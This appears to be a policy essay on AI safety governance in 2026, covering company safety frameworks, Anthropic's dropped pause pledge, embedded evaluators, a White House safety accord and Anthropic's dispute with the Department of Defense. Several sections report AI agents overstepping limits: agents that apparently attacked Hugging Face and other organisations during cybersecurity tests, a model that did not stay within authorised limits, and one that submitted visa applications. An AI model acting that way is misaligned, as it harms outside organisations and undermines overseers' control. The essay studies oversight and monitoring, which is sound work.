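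Defenders of company rules would have to show that companies keep those rules even when they lose money by doing so. Keeping a safeguard when the company loses nothing by it is weak evidence of what the company would do if a rival dropped the same safeguard and began to win its customers. Defenders would also need to show that competition will last in chips and cloud services as well as in models, and that people outside the company, including people who have never been its customers, can get a harmful rule changed.

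## Rules the AI companies write for themselves

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities in an AI model trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them. How companies treated those early promises is some of the best evidence on whether they keep their own rules when doing so becomes expensive.

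### How a safety framework works

A developer first names a capability that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It then tests its models for that capability and must apply stricter safeguards to any model that has it. Some safeguards limit what users can do, such as classifiers, which are AI systems that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without restrictions.

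OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It covers a danger only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A model with "High" capability could make existing kinds of severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could make new kinds of severe harm possible, so OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it. A group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

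The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the framework's structure but objects that it commits OpenAI to little, because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that a safeguard works.

At Anthropic, staff experts write a Risk Report on the dangers of the company's models every three to six months. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development can continue. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the board and a trust that helps choose the board's members normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

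Thresholds are hard to define. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which the policy defines as doubling the rate of progress. Suppose that each year developers normally use three times as much computing power and better methods make each unit three times as productive. Effective computing power then grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, so effective computing power would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. Anthropic clarified in July that a model would not cross the threshold by keeping progress steady while other sources of progress slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

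Tests can be inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. The people who decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold therefore have a good deal of discretion, and they work for the company that wants to release it.

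### The pledge to pause

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its own models at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive on their own. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could build stronger models before it could meet the requirements for their level. It also promised to define the tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model, and not to excuse a dangerous model on the grounds that other companies' models were just as dangerous.

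From the start, the policy had an exception for an extreme emergency in which a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. According to Williams and Freund, the company could now lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's tests in advance, which it now considered needlessly complex. In May, the month it first activated level 3 safeguards, it stopped requiring them to withstand sophisticated insiders. It said the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from the few employees who might be able to steal a model.

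Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic gave several reasons besides the ambiguous tests. It had hoped that governments would act once models became more dangerous, but the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also said a company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which had found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

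Anthropic's central reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. It argued that a developer that paused alone would let the least careful developers set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

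### What Anthropic promises now

The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its existing level 3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
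| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Sabotage important work it has access to | Report on the models' abilities, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that models won't commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
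| Automate AI research or speed it up dramatically | Research better security, log all critical development work and publish reviewed Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed teams nor insiders, including the chief executive, could use models to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. By April 2026 it had met two of them by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention, according to its revision log (Anthropic, 2026). Starting a project is much easier than making it work, so it's too early to tell much from these two goals about whether the roadmap is demanding.

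Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are controlling the risks well, it will wait until its own protections are as good. A clear lead may be rare, because leading models usually keep their position for only a few months. The second promise would no longer apply if even one competitor with such a model were careless. Neither promise would apply if several companies were racing with weak safeguards, the case that worries critics most.

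OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported in 2025.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Some critics see the change as a broken promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post defending the new version, one person recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company so that it couldn't give in to temptation later. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pledge.

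Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replied that he had always expected the policy to change a great deal. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal and that he hoped company policies would become the basis for regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Karnofsky does accept that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

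Anthropic's statements from 2023 mostly support the critics. When it announced the policy, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. For the British AI safety summit that autumn, it described a rule against releasing a dangerous model or training stronger ones until safeguards were in place. However, later versions included an exception for competitors that a close reader could have found, so by the end the pledge was weaker than many people believed.

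A commenter argued more generally that a company hasn't really committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Anthropic needed only the approval of its own leadership and board to change its commitment. Parliaments can repeal their laws too, but they usually have to do so in public, with opponents present, and voters can remove them.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first and then came to prefer it. They reason that Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the exception when the time came, or drop the pledge and explain why. They had doubted that it would ever pause, so they thought being honest about that was better than making a promise it would not keep. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments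 without the extra reporting. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report of high risk would attract much less attention.

Anthropic's argument about competition is hard to reconcile with leaving the rules to companies. The policy says third-party oversight of all frontier developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation than it does.

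### How well companies kept earlier promises

In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several failures. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, so they could have underestimated its abilities. Others weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and relaxed the margin requirement. The changes may have been sensible, but the same organisation broke the rules, judged how serious the breaches were and rewrote the rules.

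Anthropic also kept some of its promises. To meet its level 3 standard, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers for dangerous biological and chemical content and has run them since May 2025. It says it could do this at reasonable cost. It dropped the requirements for higher levels when it expected them to be far more expensive or impossible to meet alone.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies that had signed eight commitments first negotiated by the Biden administration in 2023. Their detailed rubric gave points for conduct that the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that outsiders had no evidence of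 compliance. Some of these companies may have had good security that they kept secret, but outsiders have little besides public evidence to judge whether a company is keeping a voluntary promise.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, publicly disclosed a cyberattack it had suffered earlier that week. Four days later OpenAI found that its own AI agents, which are systems that do long tasks with little supervision, had probably carried out the attack during a cybersecurity test. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and from Fortune.

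Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during its own cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest incident dated from April, at least three months before the disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic both brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined the Hugging Face attack, and METR later investigated Anthropic's incidents.

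OpenAI soon had to apply its own framework to a new model, Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability in cyberattacks. Reuters reported at the time that the company had stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company formally classified the model as Critical on 1 September. It began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning.

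In late September, after a further incident, OpenAI suspended other training of its most capable models and much of their use with outside tools. It also shelved the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks during the summer.

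These decisions are the best evidence in favour of company rules. Both companies gave up time in a race although no regulator had ordered them to, and Anthropic did so months after dropping its pledge. It had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But the companies also decided how much work to stop and what would count as safe enough to resume. Hugging Face had no say in when OpenAI resumed. The pauses came mostly after harm or a close call, whereas a safety framework should catch a dangerous capability before it causes harm.

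### Evaluators inside the companies

The incidents led to calls for a slower pace, including a letter from employees, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to only the first of these unilaterally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. Embedded evaluators could make a company's work much easier to judge, but their presence doesn't slow the work down.

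Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by testing the model. Apollo Research evaluates models and hopes to do embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the points about internal use and company procedures don't depend on who does the evaluating.

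Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. It warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or money, or if their findings hardly affect the developer's decisions.

The first dispute was over who controlled publication. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had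 already worked with controlled their own conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text but said that it redacts confidential information.

Some redactions are reasonable, since a report on a model's ability to design weapons could help someone design one. But how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and important evidence about the model's safety. If the company has the final say on what is confidential, it can withhold that evidence, and readers have to trust its safety claims without being able to check them.

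Money and business ties raise similar doubts. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits may be more independent, but they have far less money. Anthropic has discussed trials with some nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

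Employees can also help evaluators find problems, if they feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

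By late November the companies had carried out the pledges only in part. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the voluntary accord AI companies had signed at the White House in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

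### Who gets access and how models behave

Safety frameworks mostly bind the companies that write them, but those companies' decisions about access also affect everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, only to organisations it selected. It wanted defenders to repair important software before attackers could use similar tools. OpenAI later restricted Astra's full cyber capabilities in much the same way.

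There are good reasons for limiting the release, because a general release could have helped criminals everywhere at once. But it means a company chooses which banks, software firms and governments can protect themselves first. A hospital left off the list may face the same attackers as a bank on it, and it has no right of appeal. Export licences can be just as selective, but government officials decide who gets them.

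Companies also write rules for how their models behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which sets out the values they should follow and how they should weigh instructions from different people. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks OpenAI's rules first, then those of businesses that build on its models, then users' requests. These documents influence the advice millions of people get on politics, health or the law. Publishing them lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with its rules and argue about both.

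In 2023 Anthropic tried letting the public write some of these rules. In an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, about half of which overlapped in substance with Anthropic's own, and then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

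The experiment showed that public input need not make a model less capable, but it gave the public no lasting authority. Anthropic took a principle on disability rights from it for the Claude 3 models in 2024, but its own staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from several countries to judge model answers in 2025 and changed parts of the Model Spec in response. In both cases the company chose the participants and the questions and decided which answers to use.

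### The four questions

AI companies write their own rules and consult outsiders when they choose to. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Mostly employees check whether the companies keep these rules. At Anthropic, employees can report violations anonymously, and at least 200 of them see the full Risk Reports. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information, or when the trust asks for it. Embedded evaluators go further, under agreements that each company negotiates for itself.

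Within an AI company, the chief executive and the board can compel compliance with its rules by stopping a project. Evaluators can publish criticism and employees can resign, and both may embarrass the company into changing course, but neither group can halt a release. Where a law now requires a framework, that law may also give a regulator some power to compel compliance.

An AI company's board can change the company's rules or remove the people who write them, and shareholders or a trust may choose the board. Customers can take their business elsewhere. People who have never been customers have no formal way to change the rules or remove those who write them.

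## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a voluntary safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day. An executive order in June had already invited developers to show the government their strongest models before release. The accord brings the state a little further into company safety rules, because the companies made their promises alongside the president and have since agreed deadlines with his officials, but the companies still write the rules and hire the people who check them.

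### The executive order of June 2026

According to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026), plans for the order followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. The Treasury secretary and the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives about the model's risks. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the event, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

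Trump privately signed a scaled-back version of the executive order on 2 June. It gives the government 30 days to review a model, down from the 90 first proposed, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Thirty days is not especially short for this industry, since OpenAI began releasing Astra less than 30 days after first warning about it.

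The review covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop classified tests of those capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). A developer with such a model can choose whether to give the government early access. The order states that it gives no authority to require licences or permits for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

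Outsiders have little way to tell how much developers use the review. The tests are classified and the review is voluntary, so the public depends on the agencies or the company to disclose that a review took place.

A voluntary review can still put pressure on companies. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, suggests that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans, and says the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but told O'Brien that the order gave the NSA's director too much discretion over which models qualify and which "trusted partners" get early access. He feared that the government could use this power against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. That much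 discretion would also concentrate power over AI in one official, even though he works for an elected president.

### The four layers

The accord's text fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
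2. **An internal team.** Employees check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a company tests an AI agent in an environment that should have no internet connection. Monitoring software should raise an alarm if the agent gets out. The internal team might stage an escape to test the alarm, and the auditor might stage a different one. If the alarm failed and the engineers were slow to repair it, the board committee could order them to stop testing until it worked. The summer's incidents began in much this way, so working controls like these could have prevented some of them.

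However, the auditor judges only whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company chooses to monitor only a tenth of its agents' activity, and that monitoring works perfectly, an auditor could truthfully report that it operates as intended. The accord also sets no level of danger at which a company must delay a model, which makes it weaker in this respect than OpenAI's own framework.

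The agreement is also not legally enforceable, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them. Two companies could therefore both announce that they had passed an audit after very different examinations, and outsiders could not compare the results. The signatories did promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which might eventually produce a shared method.

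### Who signed and who did not

Six executives signed the accord with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and executives of the chip designer AMD and the software company Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. When officials met the signatories again on 3 December, the White House named the same six companies, except that it listed SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in xAI's place. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had apparently not joined by then.

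By the estimates given earlier, those three own about 35% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Meta together own 36%. Their absence from the accord matters less than their share suggests, because the accord concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which together rent from all three, signed for themselves. The three companies' absence matters more if Microsoft or Amazon trains its own frontier model.

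The accord also doesn't use the power that comes from owning chips. A cloud company could refuse to rent a large cluster to any developer without an outside auditor, including developers that never signed the accord, but none of the four layers includes this condition. A foreign developer such as DeepSeek is outside the accord, no matter whose chips it uses.

### The deadlines set in December

The September text had no dates, but on 3 December members of a new federal AI task force and representatives of the six companies agreed on some. Some promises in the White House statement, which Reuters reported in a story carried by CNA (2026), are stronger than others. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes one sentence of the statement more fully in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

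| Deadline | What the companies are to do | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor models' alignment in critical areas | "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for internal controls in place | "committed" |
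| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | "will aim" |

The verbs are the White House's, except the first "agreed", which is Reuters' paraphrase. The weakest verb applies to the board committee, the only body in the accord with the authority to make managers act on an auditor's findings. The technical controls also have no completion date. In September the companies declared they were committed to implementing them, and in December they agreed to announce a timetable.

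An auditor hired in December might start work a month before the company has minimum standards for its controls. The early start could be useful if the auditor helps improve the standards, but the auditor would then be judging rules it had helped write. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed up outside evaluators by mid-November, so the other four companies probably have more to do to meet the auditor deadline.

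Still, dates make failure easier to see. From January, anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor and who the auditor is, whereas without a deadline the company could say indefinitely that it was working on an audit. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord nonbinding but says the meeting "adds heft" to it.

### The case for the accord

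The accord's clearest advantage is its speed. Trump and the companies signed it ten weeks after OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and few legislatures could have passed a law in that time. Like company rules generally, it also draws on expertise and is easy to revise.

The accord could also prepare the way for legislation. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves. Legislators would find it easier to require audits once several companies had shown that audits were affordable. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

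The accord could also delay legislation by giving politicians a reason to think they need not act. Trump called it "morally binding", praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and has resisted new AI safety rules. Companies' patchy record on their voluntary commitments to the Biden administration gives some reason to doubt that self-policing will work. Agreements with a president also may not outlast his time in office. Trump repealed many of Biden's AI policies within hours of returning to office.

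When the June order appeared, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said safety frameworks should continue to develop "through democratic institutions". Neither the order nor the accord went through Congress.

### Choosing and paying the checker

The main objection to the accord is that each company chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

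Financial auditing has the same problem, and the accord's four layers look much like the system for checking company accounts. A large listed company in the United States has internal financial controls, usually an internal audit department, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. Jay Clayton, who chairs the federal task force, once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. He has pointed to that agency's and the Federal Reserve's approaches to risk management as models for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

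Listed companies also pay their auditors, but under much stricter rules. Congress tightened those rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about as much from consulting for the company as from auditing it.

| | Accounts of a listed American company | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the outside checker | Independent directors | The company, which decides who does the hiring |
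| Other business with the client | The law bans many kinds | The checker must be "independent", with no definition |
| Standard for the check | Common accounting and auditing rules | The company's own controls |
| Who supervises the checker | A public board that inspects and can punish audit firms | Nobody |
| Who sees the result | Investors and the public | The board committee |

Anthropic's choice of Accenture, with which it already had a joint business group, shows why the definition of independence matters. Financial auditors face restrictions on close business relationships with the companies they audit.

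Evidence from environmental regulation suggests that changing who chooses and pays an auditor can make a large difference. Polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Auditors chosen by the factories often reported pollution just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

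The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the choice of auditor alone mattered. Pollution is also far easier to measure than model safety. Only a few organisations can evaluate frontier models well, so random assignment would have a small pool to draw on. But the six signatories could pay into a common fund without waiting for a law, and someone other than the company under review could assign the evaluators.

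### The task force and the trade commission

Trump announced the task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. Kupor used to be a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes. Appointing people from the industry brings in knowledge but raises the risk of regulatory capture.

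The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days (until about 12 February 2027) to report to Trump on AI risks and the possible drawbacks of too much regulation. It commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Clayton and the national cyber director also run a working group on the accord.

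The task force took its first action before that meeting. According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. The task force's leaders responded by warning all AI companies that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches and hacks. The charter reportedly also proposes examining whether the law should require such notices. Until it does, the government has little means of enforcing the warning except its other dealings with the companies. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative had no lasting strategy backed by Congress.

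The FTC has firmer legal powers. It can demand documents and bring cases against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises. A signatory that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could face a case even though the accord has no legal force. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers about something important to them, and it generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Ferguson now leads the agency investigating these companies and also helps run a task force that works with them on the accord.

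### The four questions

The White House and six companies agreed on the accord's text, and each company writes its own detailed controls. The task force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, but they have no vote.

The company's own team, the auditor it hires and its directors check whether it keeps the rules. The federal working group can ask about progress, but the accord gives it no right to inspect anything.

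The accord gives nobody the power to compel compliance. The president could pressure a company through federal contracts or export licences. The FTC could act against deception, but not against a company that openly abandoned the accord.

Any signatory can leave, and the six could agree to weaken the standards they develop together. Trump or his successor could disband the task force without Congress's approval. Voters can replace the president but not the executives who signed, and they would need Congress to make the promises legally binding.

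## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense

Four days before Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the White House accord, a federal appeals court ruled that the US Department of Defense could keep the company's Claude models out of its supply chain. Anthropic had refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human approval, and the government excluded the company in response. Anthropic was trying to limit what a government could do with its product, whereas the accord is a promise by companies to limit themselves.

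### From the contract to the exclusion

Most of the facts are undisputed, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set them out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The agreement's terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but had always ruled out the two disputed uses. Those limits were in place when the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

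In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

A military operation that month made officials more suspicious. Undersecretary Emil Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to one of the department's software suppliers. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The department's records don't show what worried the executive, and Amodei told officials that Anthropic had no objection.

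On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused two days later. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Michael's memo justifying the decision had called Anthropic hostile, but on 4 March he emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

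### The legal tools

A contract's usage terms can forbid things that the law allows, and a supplier that discovers a breach can usually end the contract or sue. But Anthropic could not see the department's requests to Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model it had already delivered. The contractual limits on surveillance and weapons therefore worked only if the department chose to obey them. Anthropic also trains Claude to decline some requests, and this separate limit became important in court.

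The government's power to exclude a supplier is much stronger. Hegseth used two laws that define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252, from 2010 | Section 4713, from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" information technology |
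| Court decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force |

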